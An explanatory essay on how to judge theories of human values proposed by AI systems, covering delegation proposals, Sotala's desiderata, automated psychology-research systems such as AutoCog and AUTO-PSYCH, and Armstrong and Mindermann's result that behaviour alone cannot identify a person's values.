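# How to judge an AI's research on human values: candidate criteria of success

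## What does it mean for an AI to research human values?

A theory of human values is an explicit account of what a person or group values, how those values rank or conflict, and how they extend to new cases. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have proposed many. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, want such a theory because a system that acts on people's behalf needs some account of what those people care about. AI systems can now do part of this research, since some already design and run psychological studies on human participants. If an AI system proposed a theory of human values, people would need a criterion for deciding whether to believe it. A criterion here is a test, stated in advance, that a theory must pass to count as successful.

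The alignment literature has not settled on a definition of human values. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, saw an emerging consensus that AI should align with human values but very little work on what that means. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most do not define values and use preferences as a stand-in. They had designed their scoring sheet assuming that the papers would discuss values, and after a first pass they had to add a question about whether each paper defined the term. Their sample probably leans towards preferences, because they built it from papers citing four well-known works, most of which are about training models with human feedback.

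### The proposal to delegate

Few people could write down a complete list of what they value, and fewer would still trust it fifty years later. Delegation means having an AI system find out what people value, instead of specifying the values by hand. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this strategy in *Superintelligence* (2014) and called it indirect normativity. The designers choose a standard or a procedure, and the AI system finds out which values meet the standard or result from the procedure.

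Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, uses the ancient Greeks to motivate delegating the question of values to an AI. Had they programmed a superintelligence, they might have told it to promote personal virtues, including a glorious death in battle. Anyone who writes a list of values today could be making a similar mistake. The entry also argues that telling the machine to do whatever is right isn't enough, because the designer has to turn "right" into a question that a computer can work on. So people who delegate don't have to write the list, but they still have to choose the question.

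Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, made a concrete proposal of this kind in March 2023 on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Leike (2023), in *A proposal for importing society's values*, was concerned with decisions that apply to every user of a system, such as whether a chatbot should refuse to tell a racist joke. Company staff mostly make these decisions now. A "mini-public", a small group of randomly chosen citizens who study a question, argue about it and decide, could make them instead. But a reasonably representative one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to run, and a chatbot meets such questions by the million. Leike therefore suggested training a language model to imitate the deliberation:

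1. Collect questions that turn on values, starting with contested chatbot prompts.
2. Hire people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on them, with AI assistants to gather facts, and record what they say. Each participant also writes a page or two on the experiences and convictions behind their views.
3. Fine-tune a language model to imitate each participant, given that participant's background text.
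4. For a new question, let copies of the model with different backgrounds deliberate, and aggregate their conclusions into an answer.

Leike considered three ways to tell whether the imitation works. The first is the standard training measure, how well the model predicts the recorded text, but this tracks choices of phrasing and so is a poor measure of values. The second is to have participants rate how well the model represents their values and their reasoning. The third is to put the same question to a real mini-public and compare its decision with the model's, which he thought was closest to what matters and also the most expensive.

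The comparison with a real mini-public assumes that the model should match the mini-public's decision. Leike chose that target himself, before any model was involved. He also listed as a drawback that a democratic process can produce a bad result, and judging a result bad requires some standard other than the process. He presented the scheme as a step towards coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that an AI do what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. But his version uses people's present values, and new deliberations are recorded only after people change their minds.

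The basic objection to delegation is that someone must still judge the answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, a blog essay that discusses Leike's scheme, gives a practical example in which a jury of ordinary people reaches a conclusion about transgender people's pronouns that the AI company dislikes. The company must either go along with it or hand-pick another jury. If it rejects the first jury, it is applying a standard it never wrote down. Without such a standard, however, it cannot notice when the process has failed.

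Leike's general answer to such worries, given in an interview with 80,000 Hours, is that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. For example, a mathematician can check a proof she could not have found, because she can follow each step. It is much less clear how far this applies to values. People can reject an absurd account of what they care about, but if an account is plausible, well written and false, it is unclear what they would check it against.

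Other advocates of delegation would put the checks earlier. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for giving most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that revise their values as they reason. He first wants strong evidence that the systems have no hidden motives, do philosophy well, change their values in response to argument, hold otherwise stable preferences, and have made good decisions in lower-stakes work such as running a company. These criteria assess the researcher rather than any particular conclusion. He thinks people might disbelieve an AI whose moral conclusions diverged from their own, so on his view popular disagreement is only weak evidence against those conclusions. His tests could still draw on human judgement, since he suggests surveying professional philosophers as one way to measure philosophical ability.

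### What people do, what they value, and what is worth valuing

Leike and Bentham's Bulldog want answers to different questions, and an invented case helps to keep them apart. Ana says that her family matters to her more than anything else. She also works late every night. Two theories fit what anyone can see of her:

- **Theory A:** Ana values her career more than her family.
- **Theory B:** Ana values her family more than her career, and gives way to short-term pressure at work.

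A and B agree about what Ana does, which can be observed, but disagree about what she values, which is a question about her psychology. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) treats values in this sense as psychological facts, and lets readers substitute "desire" or "preference". Whether a career or a family is worth putting first is a question in ethics, and someone could know everything about Ana's mind without having answered it.

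The choice of theory matters in practice, because an AI assistant that accepted theory A would protect her evening work time, while one that accepted theory B would help her get home.

People's choices don't always reflect their values, and their values don't always match what is good for them, for reasons that economists and philosophers have discussed for decades. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (2026) names two in a research brief. People may prefer something because they are misinformed, or they may have adapted their preferences to narrow circumstances and stopped wanting what they cannot get. Even the psychological question of what a person values can be hard to answer. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who values smoking only because he falsely believes it does his health little harm, and leaves open whether an AI should go by what he wants now or by what he would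 want if he knew the facts.

According to Bashir's notes on his work, the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI could be aligned with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences (those shown by people's choices), informed preferences, well-being, and values. Gabriel adds that in practice an AI would be aligned with beliefs about value rather than value itself. The same limit applies to research. Leike's simulated deliberation would report what people judge to be right, whereas Bentham's Bulldog hopes for AI systems that find out what is right, if there is such a fact. A theory of human values answers the psychological question of what people value, so it can be correct about a person whose values are bad.

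### A theory of values and a fitted reward function

Much technical work on learning values uses inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that a person acts to get as much reward as possible. It searches for the reward function, a rule assigning a number to each outcome, that best explains what the person did. De Font-Reaulx argues that this function leaves out why a person values something, though it can look like a theory of values because it ranks outcomes.

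His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. An inverse reinforcement learner might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. In fact she cares about not having the flu and believes that the vaccine helps. De Font-Reaulx writes the value V of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is what the outcome is worth to her in itself, and each Impact term is the difference that o makes, by her own beliefs, to the expected value of some further outcome xᵢ. Suppose that Miriam puts the flu at −100 and no flu at 0, and thinks the vaccine lowers her risk from 40% to 10%. Being vaccinated is worth nothing to her in itself, but it moves her expectation from −40 to −10, so its value is 30. If she learns that she is immune, its value falls to zero. A reward function that credits 30 points to vaccination itself fits her past choice equally well, and it would send her back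 to the clinic.

The structure also helps with cases nobody has observed. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, though he has never met the cousin. He infers this from more basic things the cousin surely values, such as health. A table of rewards for observed outcomes does not support this kind of inference.

His own alternative is mathematical, and he hopes to see it built into inverse reinforcement learning, so mathematics itself is not the problem. His alternative also does not remove underdetermination, where the same data fit several incompatible theories. When Ben takes a can of anchovies from the shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. Earlier evidence that Ben hates anchovies would favour the misread label. For Ana, the corresponding evidence would have to show whether her late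 nights are a mistake by her own standards, which is what theories A and B disagree about.

### An early list of requirements

Kaj Sotala's *Desiderata for a model of human values* (2015) was one of the first attempts in AI safety to describe what a good account of values would be. Sotala began with Daniel Dewey's 2011 proposal that an AI should stay uncertain between many utility functions (numerical rankings of outcomes) and weight each by its probability. He objected that this gave neither people nor the AI a way to judge whether a given utility function was correct. He listed eight requirements for a model of one person's values, leaving aside how to combine the values of many, and applied them to the only such model he knew, by Can Eren Sezener. Sezener equates a person's values with a reward function, and has an AI search all possible computer programs, favouring short ones, for the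 program that most probably generates the person's rewards.

| Requirement | What the model must do | Sotala on Sezener's model |
|---|---|---|
| Useful for AI safety engineering | Let an AI check whether its model of values is correct, and let engineers judge whether a design would further those values | Useful if correct; nobody can compute its central equation, though approximations may exist |
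| Psychologically realistic | Fit what is known about people and make no false predictions about behaviour | Probably too simple, since the brain seems to have several valuation systems; the single reward could stand for their combined output |
| Testable | Make clear predictions | Too general to test accurately |
| Functional | Explain how values drive behaviour, in enough detail to simulate | Little explanation; the reward function is a black box |
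| Integrated with existing theories | Fit with psychology, neuroscience, behavioural economics and related fields | Possible in principle, absent so far |
| Suited to internal conflict | Represent an addict who wants a drug and wants not to want it | No mention; a single reward function seems to exclude conflict |
| Suited to changing values | Represent change and predict it | Treats the reward function as essentially fixed |
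| Suited to new cases | Extend existing values to new dilemmas | No obvious way to do so |

Sotala illustrates the last requirement with an example from legal history. American law once gave landowners rights to all the space above their land. After aeroplanes were invented, the law capped the height of those rights, which made air travel possible and took little from landowners. To find that compromise, a model would have needed to represent why people value owning land, rather than treat "landownership" as an indivisible concept.

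Most of the eight requirements concern what a model can express. This matters for Ana because if we assume that she always maximises one reward, we cannot express theory B and will interpret her late nights as a taste for work. But a model that met all eight could express both theories, so meeting the requirements would not settle which theory is true. Only realism and testability bear directly on whether a theory is true, and both rely on predictions about behaviour. The first requirement is a way to check correctness, but the list does not provide one.

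Sotala doubted that his list was complete and asked for additions. *Literature Review*, Turchin and Denkenberger's survey of what AI safety researchers had written about human values up to early 2019, reproduces a later version of the list. This version drops usefulness and the functional role, and adds that a theory should allow for variation between individuals and cover the full range of values. It still has no test for choosing between two theories that meet all its criteria.

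### Five criteria, and two ways to read them

Researchers could put five tests to a theory of values that an AI proposes:

- **Predictive accuracy:** the theory forecasts choices or judgements that nobody used to build it.
- **Endorsement:** the people it describes agree that it states what they value.
- **Reflective stability:** they would keep the account after more information, argument and thought.
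- **Convergence:** different methods of finding out what people value lead to the same result.
- **A reliable research process:** the AI's way of working gives correct answers on questions that have a ground truth, a known correct answer against which to check.

Each criterion can be evidential or constitutive. An evidential criterion is a fallible sign that a theory is right. A constitutive criterion defines what being right is, so a theory that meets it cannot be wrong. For example, if Ana's endorsement of an account of her values is evidence that it is correct, she may still endorse a false account because it flatters her, and a researcher should ask how often that happens. If her endorsement is what makes the account correct, she cannot endorse a false one.

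Arbital's entry contains a more demanding constitutive criterion. It describes a theory on which what is right for a person is whatever would result from extending that person's own decision-making with more knowledge, more arguments and better self-understanding. For a simple example, suppose a friend asks for orange juice but the refrigerator holds only lemonade, and you bring the lemonade because you think your friend would want it if they had seen inside. On this theory, an account of values that matched the output of the full process could not be wrong. But the entry acknowledges that nobody can run the full process, so anyone who accepts the definition still needs fallible signs of what the output would be.

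Which role a test plays depends partly on what we think values are. Turchin and Denkenberger's survey sorts theories by whether they locate values in behaviour, such as choice or approval, or inside the brain. In the behavioural theories, the values and the method of extracting them tend to merge, so a test is more likely to be constitutive. If values are in the brain and exist apart from any method of learning them, every test is evidential. The survey also quotes the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong on a common confusion between the two roles. He complains that many proposals describe a procedure for finding a person's "true" reward when no one has satisfactorily defined it, and that it is hard to make a procedure approach something undefined.

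### How much a passed test should count

The useful quantity for an evidential criterion is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a theory passes the test if the theory is right, divided by the probability that it passes if the theory is wrong. After a theory passes, multiplying the previous odds that it is right by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose that a researcher starts with a confidence of 0.5 in a theory, which is odds of 1 to 1, and that 90% of right theories pass some test. If 80% of wrong theories also pass, a pass multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 and raises confidence only to about 0.53. If 30% of wrong theories pass, a pass multiplies the odds by 3 and raises confidence to 0.75. A reader who knows only that a test "catches 90% of correct theories" therefore learns almost nothing about how much a pass should raise confidence without also knowing how many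 wrong theories pass. Failing the easier test, which 80% of wrong theories pass, is more informative than passing it, because a failure multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 and lowers confidence to about 0.33.

The probability that a wrong theory passes a test depends on which wrong theories are considered. A theory that Ana values her stapler above all else would fail nearly any test, so a test tried mostly on theories like that will look strict. Ana's late nights count heavily against the stapler theory, but they are about equally likely under theories A and B, so the likelihood ratio between those two is close to 1. A researcher who began undecided between A and B will still be undecided after watching her work late for a year.

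## What do AI systems that already run studies on people count as success?

To choose between theories of how people behave, some AI systems now look for situations in which the theories predict different things, run the experiments on people online, and write new theories based on the results. None of these systems has studied values, only narrower questions such as how people weigh expert ratings and which sequences of coin flips look random. But their builders had to decide when an AI-written theory of the mind counts as a success, and anyone who delegated research on values to an AI would probably start with the same criteria.

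### Theories that compete in experiments

In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026), Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues present AutoCog, a system that studies how people judge products from expert ratings. Participants see the ratings that several experts gave to two fictitious products, and say which product is of higher quality. Each expert has a "validity", a percentage that tells participants how likely that expert's rating is to point to the better product. Psychologists have three standard theories of how people make such choices:

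- **Take-the-best:** people go by the most reliable expert who rates the two products differently, and ignore the rest.
- **Tallying:** people count how many experts favour each product.
- **Weighted-additive:** people add up the ratings, giving more weight to more reliable experts.

Suppose a 90% expert favours product A, while an 80% expert and a 70% expert favour product B. Take-the-best predicts A, while tallying predicts B by two experts to one, and the weighted-additive rule also predicts B, by 1.5 to 0.9. This pair of products can therefore distinguish take-the-best from the other two theories, but not tallying from the weighted-additive rule.

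The researchers give AutoCog two "seed" theories to start from, limits on the experiments it may run, and a format for theories. Each theory consists of a description in words and a short program that outputs the probability of each choice. Language-model agents then repeat a cycle:

1. **Design.** Each theory has an agent that proposes an experiment its theory should win, and a statistic to measure the win. AutoCog simulates both theories to check that the statistic would separate them with 25 participants.
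2. **Data collection.** AutoCog recruits 25 people for each experiment through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each person makes about 96 choices.
3. **Arbitration.** Another agent compares the statistics from real participants with those that each theory predicted, across all the experiments so far, and decides which theory is weaker.
4. **Revision.** A further agent rewrites the weaker theory's program or replaces the theory altogether. It tries several versions and keeps the one that comes closest to all the results so far.

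One simulated run shows how this can produce a new theory. The seeds were take-the-best and tallying, but the simulated participants followed the weighted-additive rule. On trials where the seeds predicted different choices, the participants' choices matched take-the-best more often than tallying predicted but less often than take-the-best predicted. The arbitrating agent concluded that the choices depended on both the number of supporting experts and the experts' reliability, and the revising agent replaced take-the-best with the weighted-additive rule.

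This run was part of a recovery test, in which researchers plant a known strategy in simulated participants and check whether the system finds it, because the true strategy of real participants is unknown. Jagadish and colleagues planted each of the three standard rules in turn, always leaving it out of the seeds, and ran AutoCog five times on each. They measured a theory's error by comparing how often simulated people chose option B under that theory and under the planted rule, taking the mean squared difference over 24 pairs of products. The error was 0.066 for the seeds and 0.013 for AutoCog's final theories. Each run ended with two theories, and the better one had an average error of 0.0025, which did not differ significantly from the planted rule's 0.0006.

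AutoCog was less good at finding the planted mechanism. A second language model read each theory's description and code and rated how similar its decision rule was to the planted one. A score of 1 meant the same rule, 0.5 a recognisable variant and 0 an unrelated rule. The average was about 0.70 when the simulated choices contained no noise, and about 0.53 when the researchers replaced three quarters of the choices with coin flips. The 0.70 covers all 30 final theories, so it can't be fairly compared with the near-perfect match of the better theory in each run. But those 30 theories had about four fifths less error than the seeds, while their mechanisms on average were still only between a recognisable variant and the same rule.

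Language models' training data includes descriptions of take-the-best and its rivals, so AutoCog might have recovered them from memory. To check this, the researchers planted six unconventional strategies. Within five cycles, AutoCog found the exact mechanism for four of them in at least two of three runs each: alternating between the options, repeating the same choice, choosing at random, and a contrarian rule called take-the-worst. For the other two, relying on a single expert and a contrarian "anti-majority" rule, the researchers had to allow 20 cycles before the theories matched the behaviour.

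When the researchers replaced the agents' experiments with random ones, AutoCog still found take-the-best in every run but never found the odd strategies, take-the-worst and the repeating strategy. The same happened when they replaced the agents' tailored statistics with one fixed measure of the difference between theories. Jagadish and colleagues explain that using a fixed measure means deciding in advance which differences in behaviour count as evidence, so theories that differ in any other way look the same.

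AutoCog then ran on 250 real people over five cycles, and the error of its best theory fell from 0.093 to 0.0097. Those figures come from the run's own experiments, most of which AutoCog had used to revise its theories, so they partly reflect its fit to data it had already seen. On a 2014 study that played no part in the run, the winning theory had an error of 0.0377, compared with 0.0537 for the weighted-additive rule, the best of the established theories. That improvement is much smaller than the tenfold fall suggests. The winning theory raises each expert's validity to a power that varies from person to person. A power of 0 gives every expert equal weight, as in tallying, a power of 1 gives the weighted-additive rule, and a large power comes close to take-the-best.

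A second run used ratings on a scale, such as 4 out of 5, and ended with two theories tied at an error of 0.018. One was diminishing returns, where a rise from 0 to 1 counts for more than a rise from 4 to 5. The other was a threshold, where people treat each rating as a pass or a fail. The researchers preferred diminishing returns because the threshold theory predicted a nearly even split for more than half of the product pairs.

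They then preregistered three predictions of the diminishing-returns theory, publishing them and the planned analysis before collecting data from 150 new participants. The first prediction was that people would follow the new theory where it disagreed with each of the three standard rules, and they did. The second was that people would prefer an advantage low on the scale to an equal advantage higher up, and they did so in 58% of choices (indifference would give 50%). The third was that the same difference between products would matter less when all the ratings were higher. The effect was 2.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 6.1). This result is weak, although it passed the one-sided test the researchers had planned.

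The preregistered study is the strongest evidence for any AutoCog theory, because new participants' responses could have contradicted the theory. But the comparison between models did not include the threshold theory, which had tied with diminishing returns. The study therefore gives good reason to prefer diminishing returns to the older rules, but much less reason to prefer it to the threshold theory.

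### Three runs and two explanations

In *AUTO-PSYCH*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) built a similar system and ran it on people three times to see whether it would reach the same theory more than once. Participants saw two sequences of heads and tails and chose the one that looked more random. HTTHHHTH looks more random to most people than HTHTHTHT, though a fair coin is equally likely to produce either.

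AUTO-PSYCH starts from four models adapted from published theories. In one of them, people compare a sequence with a mental prototype of randomness. In another, a Bayesian model, they judge how much more likely a fair coin is to produce the sequence than some more regular process. The system then works in two loops, one inside the other. In the outer loop, agents propose a new model, generate 100 to 300 pairs of sequences and pick the pairs that should reveal most about which model is right. They score each pair c by its expected information gain:

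EIG(c) = H(M) − Σᵣ P(r | c) H(M | r, c)

Here H(M) is the current uncertainty about which model is right, P(r | c) is the probability that a participant gives response r, and H(M | r, c) is the uncertainty that would remain after that response. A pair scores zero if all the models make the same prediction about it. The agents then publish the experiment and recruit 40 people.

The inner loop works on data that the system already has. One agent looks for differences between the best model's simulated responses and people's, for example on short sequences, and another writes new models to correct them. After two rounds, the best model joins the set in the outer loop. The researchers told the agents never to blend several mechanisms in one model. Early versions had done so, and the resulting flexible mixtures did not express any particular hypothesis.

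For their recovery tests, Prystawski and colleagues removed one of the four published models from the starting set and used it to generate the responses. They also generated responses from four psychologically implausible "alien" models, such as one in which a sequence seems more random the more heads it contains. AUTO-PSYCH consistently got closer to the model behind the responses than the best remaining starting model did. It seemed to do better on the alien models, perhaps because they are simpler. Recovery was notably worse without the inner loop.

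Each of the three runs with real people consisted of three experiments and produced a model that fitted better than all four starting models, though only slightly better in the third run. The best model accounted for 66% of the variance in people's average responses. Because those responses are noisy, even a perfect model could account for only about 80%, so the best model explained 83% of the explainable variance, compared with about 70% for the best starting model. When the researchers refitted each run's best model to the data from the other two runs, the results were similar, so the good fit was not merely due to quirks of one run's participants.

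The winning models nevertheless differ in how they explain people's choices. In the models from the first two runs, people compare sequences with a prototype. In the model from the third, they make a Bayesian judgement and also mark down sequences whose heads and tails are too evenly balanced. The models' predictions are close. The largest root mean squared error between any two is 0.092, which is about the difference between predicting that 60% of people will choose the left-hand sequence and predicting that 69% will. So the three runs replicated each other's predictions quite well, but the third did not replicate the explanation from the first two.

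### Judging a finished paper

*Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system, from August 2025, in which more than 50 language-model agents produced three psychology studies. The researchers supplied a visual memory task, a mental rotation task and a questionnaire about how vividly people imagine things. The agents chose the hypotheses, planned and ran the analyses and wrote the manuscripts. The researchers checked and launched the experiment by hand, and all three studies used the same dataset from 288 participants. The computing cost about $114 per study and the participants about $4,500.

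All three papers reported little or no relationship between the things they compared. The first found no correlation between how precisely people remember what they see and how well they rotate shapes in their heads. Wehr and colleagues had no planted answer or rival theories to test the results against, so they needed another way to judge them. They say there is currently no objective test of a manuscript's quality, and they used a structured review by human experts, modelled on peer review.

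The reviewers praised the writing, the statistical methods and the checks on data quality. They also found that the papers sometimes misrepresented existing theories, contradicted themselves or drew conclusions that the data did not support. One analysis treated two perfectly correlated measures as if they were independent. A good prediction score would not have revealed most of these problems. Some of the authors work for Explore Science, the company that owns the system, so an outside review would be useful.

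The researchers also reran the third study five times from the same question and data. The analyses differed considerably, but all five runs reached the same broad conclusions. This is evidence that the conclusions don't depend on one lucky run, but weaker evidence that they are true, because the runs shared both a system and a dataset. The system had calculated that the study needed 566 participants but had usable data from 277, and rerunning the analysis could not make up for the missing data.

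### Which tests would carry over to values

Together, these three projects used five tests. All five are somewhat useful for research on values, but they change when the theory is about what people care about.

| Test | Where it appeared | With a theory of values |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery of a planted answer | AutoCog, AUTO-PSYCH | Possible only with simulated people whose values a programmer has written |
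| Prediction of held-out data | AutoCog, AUTO-PSYCH | Possible for choices and for stated judgements |
| Beating published theories | AutoCog, AUTO-PSYCH | Requires published theories that make numerical predictions |
| Replication | All three | Possible, but researchers must compare explanations as well as predictions |
| Expert review | Wehr and colleagues | Can catch bad statistics and misread literature; reviewers have no answer key for what a person values |

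Held-out prediction is the easiest criterion to transfer to research on values, though theories that disagree about someone's values can predict the same behavior. The usefulness of a comparison with published theories depends on how good those theories are. AUTO-PSYCH's builders say they compared it with simplified versions of the models in the literature. The models available for comparison in research on values might be even weaker, since the only formal model that Sotala knew of in 2015 was too general to test accurately.

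Replication needs the most care, because two studies can make the same predictions but explain them differently. If a prototype model and a Bayesian model predict the same judgments about coin flips, it makes little practical difference which one describes how people think. But for Ana, who works late and says that her family comes first, the explanation determines how an assistant should help her. Suppose that one run of an AI system concluded that she values her career more, and another concluded that she gives way to pressure. If both runs made the same predictions about her evenings, a researcher who compared only those predictions would record a successful replication.

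AutoCog and AUTO-PSYCH scored their theories on participants' choices alone, so neither tested whether people would agree with the theory as a description of themselves. Their subject matter gave little reason to test this. AutoCog's diminishing-returns theory includes what its builders call a utility function, but it describes how people use ratings to judge quality, and nobody asked the participants which product they wanted. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), which presents another automated discovery system, describes the core of both AutoCog and AUTO-PSYCH as quantitative predictive fit and notes that each covers only one type of experiment.

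No AI system seems yet to have run the whole research cycle on moral judgement or values. In the nearest precedent, human researchers were in charge. Agrawal (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used part of the Moral Machine dataset, which holds roughly forty million decisions about whom a driverless car should spare. With that much data, a machine-learning model can approximate people's underlying pattern of judgement better than the raw data do. If a simpler model of moral judgement disagrees with the machine-learning model, the simpler model has probably missed something predictable. Agrawal used these disagreements to improve the simpler model and independently validated three moral phenomena, one of them about the age at which people hold others responsible. Prediction and replication can therefore be used to judge research on moral questions, at least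 when the theory is about which judgements people make.

More recent work on moral judgement compares AI models with people but does not propose theories. *CogGym* (2026) gathers 258 experiments from 100 published papers and gives people and AI models matching versions of each. Many of its tasks have no objective ground truth, such as deciding who is to blame when several people contributed to a bad outcome. An AI model can match people's answers to such a question, but the dataset contains nothing that would show whether those answers are right.

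### Planting values in simulated people

Recovery is the only one of the five tests that compares a theory with a known truth. To apply it to values, a programmer could write two simulated versions of Ana, each of which stays at work when career and pressure together outweigh family.

| Simulated person | Career | Pressure | Family | Ordinary evening | Evening without pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
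| Career-first Ana | 5 | 0 | 3 | Stays (5 against 3) | Stays (5 against 3) |
| Family-first Ana | 1 | 4 | 3 | Stays (5 against 3) | Goes home (1 against 3) |

To tell the two apart, an AI system would have to think of asking each of them to plan an evening a month ahead, when nobody is pressing her to stay. A recovery test would show whether the system comes up with such experiments. AutoCog's failures with random experiments suggest that the choice of experiment matters a lot.

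The test could also measure the system's reliability. Suppose there are a hundred simulated people of each kind, and the system reports "family first" for 80 of the family-first people and 20 of the career-first people. That report has a likelihood ratio of 4. Someone who began with even odds that a real person puts family first should be 80% confident after seeing the report, provided that the real person resembles the simulated ones.

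Planting values in simulated people would also expose a system that repeats what people usually say about themselves. A language model has read many statements that family comes first. If it reported this about everyone, it would be right about the simulated people who put family first but wrong about those who put their career first. Stranger values would be a harder test, as the alien models were for AUTO-PSYCH. If a system could not recover planted values from simple simulated people, there would be little reason to trust it with real people.

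A pass would be less informative, because the programmer has already decided what counts as a value. In the table, Ana's 5 points for career count as a value and her 4 points for pressure do not. In the real Ana, those 4 points might be loyalty to colleagues who would otherwise have to finish her work, which many people would call a value. The system could recover every number correctly, but the programmer would still have decided which numbers are values, the most disputed part of the answer. Real people may also not have stable numbers of this kind, and we can't learn that from a test on simulated people who have them.

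Researchers could use a language model trained to imitate human participants instead of writing the simulated people by hand. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) tried this with the product task in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*. They ran AutoCog for 25 cycles on Centaur, a model trained on data from 160 psychology experiments, and then tested the two resulting theories on ten experiments with real people. The theories had errors of 0.021 and 0.034, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for the seeds. Theories that AutoCog developed from those same ten human experiments had errors of 0.018, so the simulated participants were a good substitute for real ones.

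Jagadish and colleagues acknowledge that AutoCog's arbitration could not have detected a theory that fitted Centaur but not people. They needed the human experiments to rule this out. They also expect the simulator to matter more when rival theories make similar predictions, or when the experiments are unlike those in its training data. Both conditions are likely in research on values, where the important rival theories can agree about most of what a person does. Human choices could again show whether a theory developed on simulated people predicts real behaviour. But to check in the same way whether the theory had identified people's values, researchers would need real people whose values they already knew.

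## Does predicting people's choices show that a theory of their values is right?

Researchers can always check a forecast of what someone will do, even though they don't already know any real person's values. Forecasts and outcomes are public, so two researchers who disagree about ethics can still agree on how accurate a forecast was. Good results on held-out data are also hard to fake. An author can make a theory with enough adjustable parts fit any choices they have seen, but can't adjust it to fit choices they haven't. This protection matters more when the author is a language model, which can write a convincing account of almost anyone's values but can't make a forecast more accurate by writing convincingly.

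Prediction can also distinguish between some theories of values. If the real Ana goes home whenever nobody is pressing her to stay, as the simulated family-first Ana does, then the career-first theory's prediction was wrong. But even many experiments of this kind might not rule out every theory except the right one.

### Four theories that fit every evening

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that they would not. They assumed the best possible case, in which an observer already knows a person's whole policy, meaning what she would do in every situation, including those that never come up. The observer has nothing more to learn from watching her. They then split the person into two parts. The reward function R gives the value she puts on each action in each situation. The planner p turns those values into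 behaviour, and includes all her skill, habits and biases. Applying the planner to the reward gives her policy π:

p(R) = π

The observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. For Ana, at least four pairs of p and R give the right policy. Each cell in the table lists the value she puts on staying at work, then the value she puts on going home.

| Theory | How Ana turns values into action | Ordinary evening | Evening without pressure | What would help her |
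|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal Ana | Picks the option she values more | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Leaving her evenings alone |
| Self-defeating Ana | Picks the option she values less | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Getting her to do the opposite of what she does |
| Habitual Ana | Follows a fixed routine, whatever she values | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Nothing helps or harms her |
| Pressured Ana | Picks the option she values more, unless someone presses her to stay | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | Getting her home on ordinary evenings |

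All four theories predict that Ana stays on ordinary evenings and goes home on the others. In the Loyal Ana theory, she values being there when her colleagues need her. In the Self-defeating Ana theory, she has the opposite values and also the opposite way of turning values into choices, so she makes the same choices.

In general, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. A complete record of someone's behaviour therefore cannot rule out any account of her values. The likelihood ratio between any two of the four theories is exactly 1, however many evenings are observed.

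Predictive accuracy therefore can't be a constitutive criterion, one that makes a theory right. All four theories predict Ana's choices perfectly, but they contradict each other, so they can't all be right.

Because of this ambiguity, an AI acting on Ana's behalf could serve her values badly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how badly using regret, the difference between the best result achievable by her values and the result she actually gets. Using a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever the AI does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function consistent with everything it has observed.

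### Why simplicity does not pick out the right theory

Most people would reject the theory of a self-defeating Ana as absurd. When an absurd theory fits the data, scientists often apply Occam's razor, the rule that simpler theories deserve more confidence. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of the theory.

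By this measure, the loyal, self-defeating and habitual theories all do well, because a program for any of them needs only Ana's policy and a few extra lines. For habitual Ana, those lines follow the policy and set every reward to zero. For loyal Ana, they give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to anything else, then pick the action with the highest reward. The program for self-defeating Ana is the loyal one with two minus signs added. No accurate theory can be much shorter than these, because adding a line that runs the theory would turn it into a program for her policy.

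Pressured Ana probably needs a longer program. It has to specify how much more she values family than work, which kinds of pressure move her and how strongly, and similar details for all her other biases. Real biases take a lot of detail to describe. One of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. In one experiment the number was the last digits of people's social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A theory that treats anchoring as a bias must include the size of the effect in each case.

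Simplicity also doesn't help us choose between the theory that Ana is pressured and a theory that reverses both her values and her planner. On the reversed theory, she values work more than family but usually picks what she values less, and the program for it is about the same length.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the three short theories are close to the minimum length, provided that the programming language can briefly express operations such as reversing a sign. They only conjectured that any sensible theory is longer, and their arguments for this are mostly qualitative.

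A reasonable objection to the conjecture is that if Ana's brain really does weigh up her values and then give way to pressure, the shortest program for her behaviour may do the same. A search for short programs would then find pressured Ana first, and habitual Ana would need extra lines. This may be right, but it relies on the strong assumption that values and planning are separate parts of what the brain computes. It also doesn't deal with the mirror image. Reversing the signs twice brings back the original theory, so a programming language could treat either theory as the plain version and the other as the one with extra minus signs.

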